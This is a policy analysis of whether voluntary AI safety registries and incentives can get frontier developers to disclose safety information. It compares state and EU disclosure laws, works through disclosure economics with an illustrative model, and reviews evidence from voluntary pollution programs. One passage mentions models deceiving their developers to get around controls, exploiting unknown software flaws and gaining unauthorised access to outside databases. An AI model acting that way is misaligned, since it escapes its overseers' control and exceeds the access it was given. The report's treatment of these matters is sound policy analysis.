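# Can incentives and voluntary registration get AI developers to disclose safety information?

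## What is a voluntary AI safety registry, and what would it add to existing law?

A voluntary AI safety registry is a list, kept by a government or another body, where AI developers can register themselves or their models and file specified information about the dangers those models pose. Because joining is optional, the body that runs the registry can encourage it with benefits that go only to participants, such as protection from some lawsuits, lighter inspection, government contracts or public recognition. The most important entries would come from frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

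The registry collects safety information, which is whatever a developer knows about its models' dangerous capabilities, test results, safeguards, security and incidents. Several governments have begun to order developers to disclose this information. A voluntary registry is an option for governments that will not do so, or that want to know more than their laws require.

### Who knows what

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) wrote in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that policymakers and customers knew only what the companies had chosen to tell them about the leading models, and that even the companies could only guess at what their rivals had built.

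Companies in most industries know more about their products than regulators do, but the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that this gap is harder to close in AI. A regulator can buy a car and crash it to learn how it behaves in a collision, and patents force inventors to publish how many other technologies work. Trade secrecy protects the methods behind frontier models, however, and universities cannot afford to train copies for study. Outsiders can question a finished model, but that does not reveal which filters shape the answers or whether the developer has since changed the model.

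Developers also have limited knowledge of their own models. Hadfield stresses that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will appear as models grow. Even an honest filing would contain only what the developer had thought to test for.

Safety information comes in six main kinds, and developers can safely publish more of some than of others. California has already had to sort them in a 2025 law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The sorting below follows the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws.

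- **Capability tests** measure whether a model could, for instance, give expert help to someone making a biological weapon. Large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results when they release a model.
- **Risk frameworks** are a company's written protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Large developers publish these.
- **Safeguards** are the measures that keep a dangerous capability from doing harm. The public gets a description of the developer's approach, inside the framework.
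- **Security** here means above all the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. The framework covers this as well, but a developer may black out details that would weaken its defences.
- **Incidents** go in confidence to the state's Office of Emergency Services. From January 2027 the office must report anonymised, aggregated information about them each year.
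- **Models in internal use only** never reach a customer, so no release triggers a public report. The state receives confidential summaries of any risk assessments the developer has made of such use.

California's legislature justified the confidential part by arguing that publication could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes a similar division. It would make frameworks and test results for released models public, but keep quarterly filings on how far a company has automated its own AI research confidential, apart from a summary of the portion about safety, evaluation and oversight. Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to be frank, but it also means that only the government can notice when a filing is wrong.

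### Registries, promises and opt-in rules

People use "voluntary" for arrangements that work differently. In a registry, participants file information with another party in a fixed form, and a filing can be incomplete, late or false. In a commitment scheme, companies publicly promise certain practices, such as testing models before release. They may or may not have to report on whether they kept their promises, and a company can keep all of them without telling the government anything.

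Opt-in regulation is closer to a bargain, in which a company accepts binding rules it could have avoided and the law gives it something in return. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, is an example. A frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" its model caused if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements for AI, or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The reward is large, and the bill's summary mentions no check on the quality of the published documents.

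Real programs mix these forms. A government could run a registry, require developers to make a set of promises to join, and give those that join a liability shield. It still helps to consider the parts separately, because a scheme can get developers to make promises without getting them to disclose information.

### The registry proposals chose compulsion

The best-known plans for an AI registry are mandatory. Hadfield and colleagues proposed legally requiring developers to register any model somewhat more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Developers would describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities in a file that only the government would see. To register, they would not have to hand over the model or its training data, or meet any safety standard. A deceptive or inadequate filing would bring substantial penalties, at a minimum removal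 from the register, and the law would forbid anyone to use an unregistered model.

The fullest design is that of McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, a report that Hadfield co-wrote. Their registry is a central database of frontier models, with ordinary commercial details alongside safety information, and developers would have to file before public release and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The list of contents is long:

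- who the developer is, and whether the model is open-source
- the number of parameters and the amount of computing power used in training
- the amount, type and origin of the training data
- a high-level description of the architecture, and general information about the hardware
- the security standards that protect the model's key components
- the methods and results of any evaluations the developer has run
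- what the model does, and how the developer monitors it after release

McKernon and colleagues say the registry should mostly gather facts that the developer already has, without requiring a licence or setting mandatory standards. A developer that failed to comply would pay a fine set as a percentage of its annual turnover. They defend the idea by pointing out that registration is common in other industries. Food plants, drug makers and medical device companies register with the US Food and Drug Administration, and chemical suppliers in the EU must register any substance they make or import above one tonne a year.

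In her 2026 restatement, Hadfield asks developers to disclose computing power and parameter count; the quantity, nature and sources of the data; the tests they have run; and what they know about the model's capabilities and risks. She calls the aim "legibility", the political scientist James Scott's term for the state's ability to see what it governs. Developers would not have to run any particular test. It would be useful to know if a developer had run none, and the developer would presumably say so.

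The 2023 proposal would make registration compulsory, despite the light burden, partly to separate companies that comply from those that don't. Hadfield and colleagues expected nearly everyone who complied to be harmless, and saw much of the value in exposing those who tried to evade the duty. A voluntary registry loses most of that value, because a company may stay off it out of legal caution rather than because it is hiding something. A company missing from a compulsory register has broken the law, which gives an investigator somewhere to start.

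### Restaurants with mice

A second problem with a voluntary scheme is what economists call adverse selection, the tendency of an offer to attract the participants its makers least want, because the offer is worth most to them. Suppose a town offers a window sticker and half the usual number of health inspections to any restaurant that promises to log every fault in its kitchen and send the log to the town hall. A restaurant with mice gains much more from this than a spotless one, because it has more to lose from inspections, so it signs up at once.

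If the restaurant with mice then sends in blank logs, it is a shirker, a participant that takes the benefits of a program without doing what it promised. The café across the road never joined, but it gets more business once the town is known for clean kitchens. It is a free rider, someone who benefits from others' efforts without contributing. Shirkers are also free riders, but they have the program's sticker.

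The Illinois liability bill carries the same risk. Protection from lawsuits is worth most to a developer that privately expects to be sued. Whether that developer signs up and withholds safety information depends on how much disclosure would harm it and whether anyone would notice the omission.

### What the law already compels

By December 2026 three American states had passed laws requiring frontier developers to disclose safety information, but only California's SB 53 was in force, having taken effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm DLA Piper had expected it to be the country's broadest public transparency law for AI developers (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025).

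SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework on ten topics, review it yearly, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Each new model needs a transparency report. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

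The penalty under SB 53 is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A large developer is also liable if it breaks its own published framework, so the law makes a formerly voluntary promise enforceable. But $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have duties to publish and report, but the penalty clause does not cover them, so they face no fine for failing to do so.

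New York's governor signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after industry pressure had led to lighter requirements (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). The final version followed in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Act's coverage matches California's, but developers have 72 hours to report an incident and repeat violations can cost $3 million each (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Large developers must file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in the state and renew it every two years.

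Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It requires a similar statement every year from January 2027, with a fine of $1,000 for each day the statement is missing, and the state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. From January 2028, developers must also publish a framework and hire an independent auditor each year. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements, which is narrower than checking whether the model is safe.

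New York and Illinois have both legislated a compulsory registry of large developers. Hadfield found it striking that the United States had no registration regime specific to AI (China registers algorithms and chatbots). The two state laws only partly address her concern, because the statements list company names, addresses, owners and contact people, but not the technical facts that she and McKernon wanted on file, such as training data and parameter counts.

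The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way to show compliance.

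| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (as adopted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Heaviest duties fall on | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Models with systemic risk, presumed over 10²⁵ operations |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
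| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

US law could change quickly. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. If Congress displaced the state laws and put little in their place, a voluntary registry would add far more to existing law. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that copying SB 53 into federal law carries a different risk, because Congress may take years to fix an outdated definition even when everyone agrees on the fix, while California can amend its statute in the next session.

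*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point, even though the think tank generally favours free markets. The California legislature justified compulsory disclosure in the text of SB 53 by finding that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted published frameworks, but not all of them were reporting consistently or in enough detail.

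### What is left for volunteers

A government wastes a reward if it gives it to developers for information it can already demand. A voluntary registry is therefore useful only for information that existing laws don't cover, and they leave out a lot.

Incident reporting is the clearest example of what a registry could add, because all three states define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. An incident without actual harm counts only if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.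 *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes models that have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. On a plain reading of the laws, developers could keep many such episodes to themselves. Near misses like these, including weight thefts that have not led to death or injury, would be the most useful reports for a registry to collect.

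The American laws require developers to summarize their risk assessments and results, but a developer can do that without showing how hard it tried to find a dangerous capability. ARI objects that the state laws do not guarantee that a company's framework is adequate, so a company can comply by faithfully following a weak one. A registry could ask volunteers for full test methods and results, or for an outside opinion on the framework.

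The laws require little disclosure about models that developers use only in-house. California requires developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use, either quarterly or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Under New York's law, developers need the state's agreement on the schedule. ARI is especially worried about the automation of AI research, because the companies that hold the evidence of how fast it is progressing have strong incentives to keep that evidence private. Ziosi and colleagues also list this automation among the problems California has yet to address.

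Some developers are exempt from the heavier duties. A well-funded company that trains a huge model but has sold little so far is not "large" under any of the three state laws, and a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model, however capable. SB 53 already contains a tiny voluntary scheme for this gap. It encourages frontier developers to report critical incidents involving their models below that threshold, but neither requires nor rewards doing so.

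### Four tests

The rest of the inquiry judges every program, in AI or elsewhere, by the same four questions.

1. **Do the developers that matter join?** Fifty small firms on a registry are worth less than the handful at the frontier. A registry that attracts everyone except the most reckless frontier developer has missed the one it needed most.
2. **Are the reports true?** An omission can mislead as badly as a lie, and is harder to punish.
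3. **Do they contain anything new?** The comparison is with what the law already compels and what companies already publish. A registry full of links to existing frameworks fails here even if every word on it is accurate.
4. **Does participation last when it becomes costly?** Filing is cheap while the test results are dull. The cost arrives with the first finding that could delay a release or give a plaintiff's lawyer something to quote, and a voluntary participant is free to leave at that point.

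## Why would a developer disclose safety information it could keep private?

A developer with good test results has an incentive to publish them, because customers and officials will think better of the developer. Economists worked out in the early 1980s that the same incentive can push sellers with poor products to disclose too. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes each hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet about the number but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. If the box has no label, the buyer concludes that it is empty.

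Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for any interested party that supplies evidence to a decision-maker. One of his examples is a regulated firm facing its regulator. In his model, the decision-maker responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the party's best reply is to disclose everything. Economists call this unraveling.

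### Five developers

Suppose five frontier developers have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and each knows its own score. The audience, made up of customers and officials, values a developer that discloses at its true score. It values each silent developer at the average score of the silent group. If all five start out silent, disclosure spreads downwards:

1. The audience values everyone at 60, the average of all five. The developers at 80 and 100 gain by disclosing.
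2. The silent group is now 20, 40 and 60, with an average of 40. The developer at 60 discloses.
3. That leaves 20 and 40, with an average of 30. The developer at 40 discloses.
4. Only the developer at 20 is left, and the audience knows its score whether it discloses or not.

If real markets worked this way, governments would need neither a registry nor a disclosure law. Grossman distinguishes laws that compel disclosure from laws that ban lying, and in his model a ban on lying is enough. California already bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

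The argument is strongest when disclosure has no drawbacks for the developer, because large enough drawbacks can stop the process partway. It also requires an audience that knows the developer has the information and assumes the worst if the developer doesn't disclose it. Safety information meets all three conditions poorly.

### What silence saves

The economist Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure to the argument in 1983. Suppose each of the five developers loses 15 points by disclosing. The developers at 80 and 100 still disclose, since they net 65 and 85, more than the average of 60 they would get by staying silent. The developer at 60 then discloses too, because it nets 45 and the remaining silent group averages 40. The process stops there, because the developer at 40 would net 25 by disclosing but gets 30 by staying silent along with the developer at 20.

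The least safe developer does well out of this, since the audience values it at 30 instead of 20. The developer at 40 pays for that with a value 10 points below its true score, and still finds silence cheaper than setting the record straight. Higher costs silence safer developers too:

| Cost of disclosing | Developers that stay silent |
|---|---|
| Under 10 | 20 only, so the audience can work out its score |
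| Between 10 and 20 | 20 and 40 |
| Between 20 and 30 | 20, 40 and 60 |
| Between 30 and 40 | 20, 40, 60 and 80 |
| Over 40 | All five |

These results assume that everyone starts out silent. With a cost of 15, an outcome with more disclosure would also last if the developers reached it. If the audience already expects the developer at 40 to disclose, it assumes that a silent developer is the one at 20, so the developer at 40 prefers to disclose and net 25 rather than stay silent and get 20. Smith proves in the Stanford lecture notes *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that when two such outcomes exist, no firm does better in the one with more disclosure. Here the two least safe developers get 20 and 25 instead of 30 each, and the other three get the same as before. Developers therefore have a common interest in keeping silence normal, and a government could get more disclosure without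 paying for it by making disclosure expected.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, warn against assuming that any disclosure cost must produce silence. If disastrous outcomes are common enough, silence looks so alarming that firms disclose despite the cost. In the example, lowering the worst score from 20 to 0 is enough. The last two developers would then average 20, so the one at 40 would rather disclose and net 25. Frontier AI might fit this case, since the worst outcome is a catastrophe, but only if the audience believes that a silent developer could be that dangerous.

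*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) describes Verrecchia's later result that firms disclose more readily when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more. By that logic, better tests for dangerous capabilities would lead developers to disclose more results without any new law.

A flat cost of 15 understates the cost of disclosure for unsafe developers, because in practice the cost depends on what the safety information shows. A clean test result may cost little more than the staff time to write it up, while a bad one can delay a release or lead to a lawsuit. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested that without some legal protection for those who report, companies may have strong reasons to suppress information that would help everyone understand the risks.

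AI companies' disclosures fit this picture. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of company disclosure, found that companies disclose less about their models' risks than about their capabilities. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed evaluations of how well their safeguards worked. Companies were much more open about terms of use, which can help them defend themselves in court. Firms also like to share news about capabilities. Smith's notes give technical progress as an example of information that may discourage competitors, which gives a firm a second reason to announce it.

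### Nothing to disclose, or something to hide?

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In his model, outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

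Suppose disclosure is free and there are five more developers, with the same spread of scores from 20 to 100, that have run no safety tests and can't prove that they haven't. If the tested developers at 60, 80 and 100 disclose, the silent group consists of the five untested developers and the tested ones at 20 and 40. The audience rates each of them at the group's average, about 51. The tested developer at 40 therefore gains about 11 points by staying silent, and the one at 20 gains about 31. The untested developers average 60 but are also rated at 51, because the audience suspects them of hiding bad results.

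Bertomeu and colleagues combine Verrecchia's and Dye's explanations. In their model, each firm knows its own cost of disclosure, but outsiders can only guess at it. The model treats a firm without information as one whose cost is infinite. This fits AI developers well, because an outsider who sees no test results cannot tell whether the developer is protecting a trade secret, is hiding a bad result or has no results to disclose. When Bertomeu and colleagues fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts, they estimated that costs were high on average and varied a great deal between firms. The forecasts also included plenty of bad news, which a model with one fixed cost would rule out. Smith suggests that managers may release bad news to build a reputation for candour, or because they fear lawsuits for withholding it. Both motives could apply to an AI developer.

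A registry can ask each developer to state whether it ran a given test, which makes it harder to feign ignorance. A developer that ran the test and answers "no" has lied rather than merely withheld information.

The developer still chooses what to test. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) studies senders who make that choice without their audience seeing it. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) models a sender who runs a series of private experiments and can prove each result he shows, but not that he has shown them all. A developer could run a test ten ways and file the most reassuring result without reporting any false numbers.

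Milgrom's proof depends on the buyer being able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he calls an extreme form of verification. He also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. In one equilibrium of that case, the seller always reports the most favourable facts, as many as the buyer can absorb. The buyer assumes that the rest are worse but never learns how much worse. Frontier developers run far more tests than a registry official can study, so a short summary leaves them plenty of room to report only the most favourable results.

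### Audiences that think well of silence

Unraveling also requires an audience that assumes the worst when information is withheld, and people in experiments often don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information and a receiver then had to respond. They also asked both sides what they believed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, and those who expected a mild reaction withheld more.

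Receivers were too trusting without repeated feedback. That is a problem for AI safety, where an official who places too much trust in a filing with little information may not discover the mistake for years, if ever. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) describes the same pattern across earlier experiments in which only one attribute of the product mattered.

A modest amount of trust is enough to stop the process. In the example of five developers with no disclosure costs, the process stops early if half the audience values any silent developer at the average of 60 and the other half reasons correctly. Once the top three have disclosed, the half that reasons correctly values the remaining two at 30 each, so silence is worth 45 overall. The developer at 40 then has no reason to disclose, because it is valued more highly if it stays silent.

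Some audiences are reluctant to be sceptical. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2025) varied whether the hidden information reflected on the receivers, and found that people were significantly less sceptical when the sceptical conclusion threatened their self-image. They were no more sceptical than usual when it flattered them. An official who has publicly vouched for a developer may also find it hard to be sceptical, although the experiment did not test officials.

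Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) varied the cost of disclosure in a laboratory game, and whether people decided all at once or, in effect, one after another. Disclosure was virtually complete when costs were low and decisions were sequential. Both conditions reduce how much people have to reason about each other. A registry that published filings as they arrived would similarly let developers see the number of others who hadn't disclosed fall.

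Public recognition, however, could lead developers to disclose less. *When Public Signals Backfire* examines how senders disclose private information when partly naive receivers also see a public signal related to it. In the laboratory, senders disclosed less when the signal was more favourable, because receivers relied on it when senders disclosed nothing. Receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without the signal, and the loss was greatest when the signal was moderately reliable. A registry badge that any developer can get by filling in a form may well be a signal of that kind.

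### Adding a reward

Since developers have good reasons to keep safety information private, a government may have to give them incentives to disclose it. The model below is an illustration made for this report, and its numbers are invented.

A developer facing a voluntary registry has three options. It can stay out. It can join and report honestly, which earns a reward R and costs c, where c includes staff time, lost secrets and any harm the developer suffers from what it reports. Or it can join and shirk, by filing something empty or misleading at no cost. The registry catches a shirker with probability p, takes away its reward and makes it pay a sanction S. The average payoffs are:

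- staying out: 0
- honest participation: R − c
- shirking: (1 − p)R − pS

A developer reports honestly only if it prefers honesty to both staying out and shirking. It prefers honesty to staying out if R ≥ c, and to shirking if R − c ≥ (1 − p)R − pS, which simplifies to p(R + S) ≥ c. A shirker that the registry catches loses R + S compared with one that gets away with it, so the second condition requires the average loss from detection, p(R + S), to be at least the cost that shirking saves, c.

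Suppose there is a safe developer with c = 2, whose reports contain little that could hurt it, and a risky one with c = 8. If the reward is 5 and nobody checks the reports, both developers shirk, even the safe one, because they can submit a blank form and still get the reward.

If the registry catches half of all shirkers but only takes back the reward, shirking is worth 2.5 on average. The safe developer earns 3 by reporting honestly, so it reports, but the risky developer would lose 3 by doing so, so it shirks. The registry then gets good files from the safe developer and a misleading one from the risky developer, which it most needs to understand.

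With a sanction of 6, shirking has an expected payoff of −0.5, so the risky developer leaves the registry. The remaining files are accurate. The registry has no information on the risky developer, but everyone can at least see that it is missing.

To get honest reports from both developers, the government has to set the reward above the risky developer's cost and make the sanction large enough that cheating earns less than honesty. With the same checks, a reward of 9 and a sanction of 8 are enough, because the risky developer then earns 1 by being honest and 0.5 by shirking. This is expensive for the government because it also pays the safe developer 9 for reports that cost that developer 2.

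A government that could not impose sanctions would need a reward of at least 16 to keep the risky developer honest. If checks were weak and the registry caught only one shirker in ten, a reward of 9 would have to be combined with a sanction of at least 71. So if the law caps fines, the checks must catch at least a certain share of shirkers.

### Charging developers that stay out

The government could also penalize developers that don't register, for example with a fee or more frequent inspections. With the reward still at 5, the detection rate still at one half, and a penalty of 4 for staying out, joining honestly is better than staying out if the reward and penalty add up to at least c. For the risky developer they add up to 9, the same as the larger reward, but the government gives out less in rewards.

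The other condition does not change, because a shirker avoids the charge too. With a sanction of 6, the risky developer stayed out of the registry before the charge was introduced. The charge makes it register, but it then shirks, because shirking costs it 0.5 on average and honesty costs it 3. The government could previously see that the developer was missing from the registry. Now it has a misleading file, which is arguably worse than if it had done nothing. If the sanction is 12, shirking costs 3.5 on average, and honesty becomes the cheapest of the three options.

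| Reward R | Detection p | Sanction S | Charge for staying out | Average payoff from shirking | Safe developer (c = 2) | Risky developer (c = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Any | 0 | 5 | Shirks | Shirks |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | Honest, gets 3 | Shirks |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 | −0.5 | Honest, gets 3 | Stays out |
| 9 | 0.5 | 8 | 0 | 0.5 | Honest, gets 7 | Honest, gets 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 | −0.5 | Honest, gets 3 | Shirks |
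| 5 | 0.5 | 12 | 4 | −3.5 | Honest, gets 3 | Honest, gets −3 |

A penalty for staying out can replace part of the reward, but not the checking. The registry could make shirking less attractive by expelling shirkers and then charging them the penalty for staying out. In the case with a sanction of 6, that raises the total penalty to 10 and the average loss from detection to 7.5. The risky developer still shirks, because shirking saves it 8.

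### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the reward is worth the same to every developer, which is roughly true of a cash payment but not of protection from lawsuits. Suppose a liability shield is worth 1 to the safe developer and 9 to the risky one, and a developer that shirks has a one-half chance of being caught and facing a sanction of 2. The safe developer stays out because the shield is worth less than the cost of reporting. The risky developer joins and shirks, for an average gain of 3.5. The shield therefore attracts only the developer that shirks, which is a case of adverse selection. Evidence from pollution control bears on whether real programs have this problem.

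The model also assumes that the registry never punishes an honest developer by mistake. If the registry wrongly penalised one honest participant in ten, the scheme with a reward of 9 and a sanction of 8 would fail. The risky developer would go back to shirking, because honest reporting would leave it 0.7 worse off on average instead of 1 better off. Safety test results can often be interpreted in more than one way, so some mistakes are likely.

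A developer can also influence its chance of being caught. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models an AI vendor that chooses how easy its system is to audit, and this choice partly determines the chance that usable evidence of harm turns up. A developer that plans to shirk therefore has an incentive to keep poor records. A registry can counter this by using auditors who do not rely on the developer's own evidence.

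*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that developers can report only what they know, so honest reports may also contain very little. A developer that skips the tests it expects to fail can easily meet both conditions and tell the registry nothing useful. A reward for disclosure could encourage this unless the registry also requires certain tests.

Safety is fixed in the disclosure model, since each developer has a given c and chooses only what to report. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) instead analyses the decision to invest in safety, and finds that audits and fines increase safety spending but reduce the profits from adopting AI, which might slow its adoption. The disclosure model also treats each developer in isolation, whereas a developer in a race has to consider what its rivals will do with the time it spends on reporting. A later discussion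 of the game theory of AI races takes up this problem.

Finally, a developer may not know its c when it joins. It might register with a cost of 2 and discover a dangerous capability a year later that raises the cost to 8. If the reward is 5, the registry catches half of all shirkers and there is no sanction, the developer does best to report honestly until it discovers the capability and to shirk after that. By then it has filed honestly for a year, so officials have less reason to doubt its next filing.

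## Who joined voluntary pollution programs, and did they do what they promised?

Members have good reason to shirk when a program rewards them all without checking any. The best evidence on whether companies actually shirk comes from pollution control. Since 1987, larger American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year, whether or not they belong to a voluntary program. Researchers can therefore compare members with non-members on the same measure.

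### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing members of a voluntary program with non-members can mislead. In 1991 the EPA began inviting companies to join its 33/50 program and cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Between 1990 and 1996, members' releases fell by 59.3 percent and non-members' by 42.9 percent. The EPA cited figures like these as signs of success, but Innes and Sam (2008) warn in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* that the members might have cut their pollution anyway.

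A company that already plans to replace an old, dirty factory can promise a large cut in emissions without doing anything extra, so it has a good reason to join. If enough members are in that position, their emissions will fall faster than other companies' even if the program does nothing. Members could also improve more slowly than other companies even if the program is helping them, because companies that are struggling to cut their emissions may join to get technical help or to look better than they are.

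Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as size, industry and past emissions, but not for a company's private plans, which aren't recorded in any database. They can also use a fixed-effects model, which compares each company with itself before and after it joined. This removes any permanent difference between companies, but it works poorly if few companies join or leave during the study.

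A more ambitious method uses an "instrument", something that makes a company more likely to join but has no direct effect on the pollution under study. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* gives the example of Dow Chemical. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining a program that covers all its plants then costs Dow less, because it has to do part of the work anyway. But that pressure gives Dow no direct reason to clean up a plant in Louisiana. If Louisiana plants owned by companies in this position become cleaner than similar plants elsewhere, the program is the likely cause. The reasoning fails if Dow's engineers apply what they learned in New Jersey to the plant in Louisiana.

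All these methods understate a program's benefits if it also prompts non-members to clean up.

### Promises without checks

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 percent in a decade. As a condition of membership, the industry's main trade association required companies to accept the program's ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

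The codes did not specify how much pollution was acceptable. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could satisfy the demand for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

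King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business. They then scored each facility by the difference between its actual and predicted emissions. Members were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than non-members, and they were dirtier than other companies in the same lines of business.

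Most of the dirtier companies were already in the trade association when Responsible Care began, so the program did not create most of what looks like adverse selection. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data, 89 percent of the yearly records for members' plants belonged to companies that had joined the association before the program existed. King and Lenox found no evidence that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990, or that clean ones left to avoid the association's bad reputation.

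Members then improved more slowly than non-members in King and Lenox's main analysis. The difference was no longer statistically significant in their fixed-effects model, which relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, when membership grew only from 130 to 160 companies. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the program did harm, and more confident that it did not speed up members' progress.

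Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to adjust for which companies joined, using instruments like the one in the Dow example. They followed 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 companies from 1988 to 2001 and measured toxic air pollution per employee. In a simple comparison, members' plants polluted much more than other plants. Most of that gap disappeared after the adjustment, which suggests that companies with persistent pollution problems were more likely to be members. The remaining effect of joining was somewhere between a 2 percent cut and a 12 percent increase. Pollution per employee was falling by about 6 percent a year at the average plant, so even the most favourable estimate equals only about a third of one year's average decline.

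When the pair enlarged the sample to 3,278 plants, they found that joining the program raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants.

King and Lenox suggest that a promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution because a shared standard can act as a "smoke screen", making good and bad companies look alike to outsiders. A company that no longer stands out attracts less pressure from campaigners, and after an accident it can show that it followed accepted practice. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger add that regulators may have watched members less closely, though they could not tell from their study which explanation was right.

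### Joining because it was free

The EPA's WasteWise program is the most relevant to a safety registry, because researchers could see whether members filed their reports. It began in 1994 and encouraged businesses and other organisations to reduce their waste. Members registered, set their own goals and agreed to report their progress each year. They paid nothing, received free technical advice and could advertise their membership whether or not they reported.

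According to Delmas and Keller's *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs* (2005), only about 150 members, at most a fifth of the total, reported in 1999. The EPA had never dropped a member for failing to report. In the incentive model's terms, the program offered a small reward, and members had no chance of losing it for that.

Delmas and Keller sent a questionnaire to all 947 members in December 1999 and received 106 replies. Of the respondents, 64 said they were reporting, a higher share than in the membership as a whole. Members were more likely to report if they had joined to improve relations with the EPA and to learn about waste reduction, and less likely if they had joined because it was free. Support from the chief executive was also associated with more reporting.

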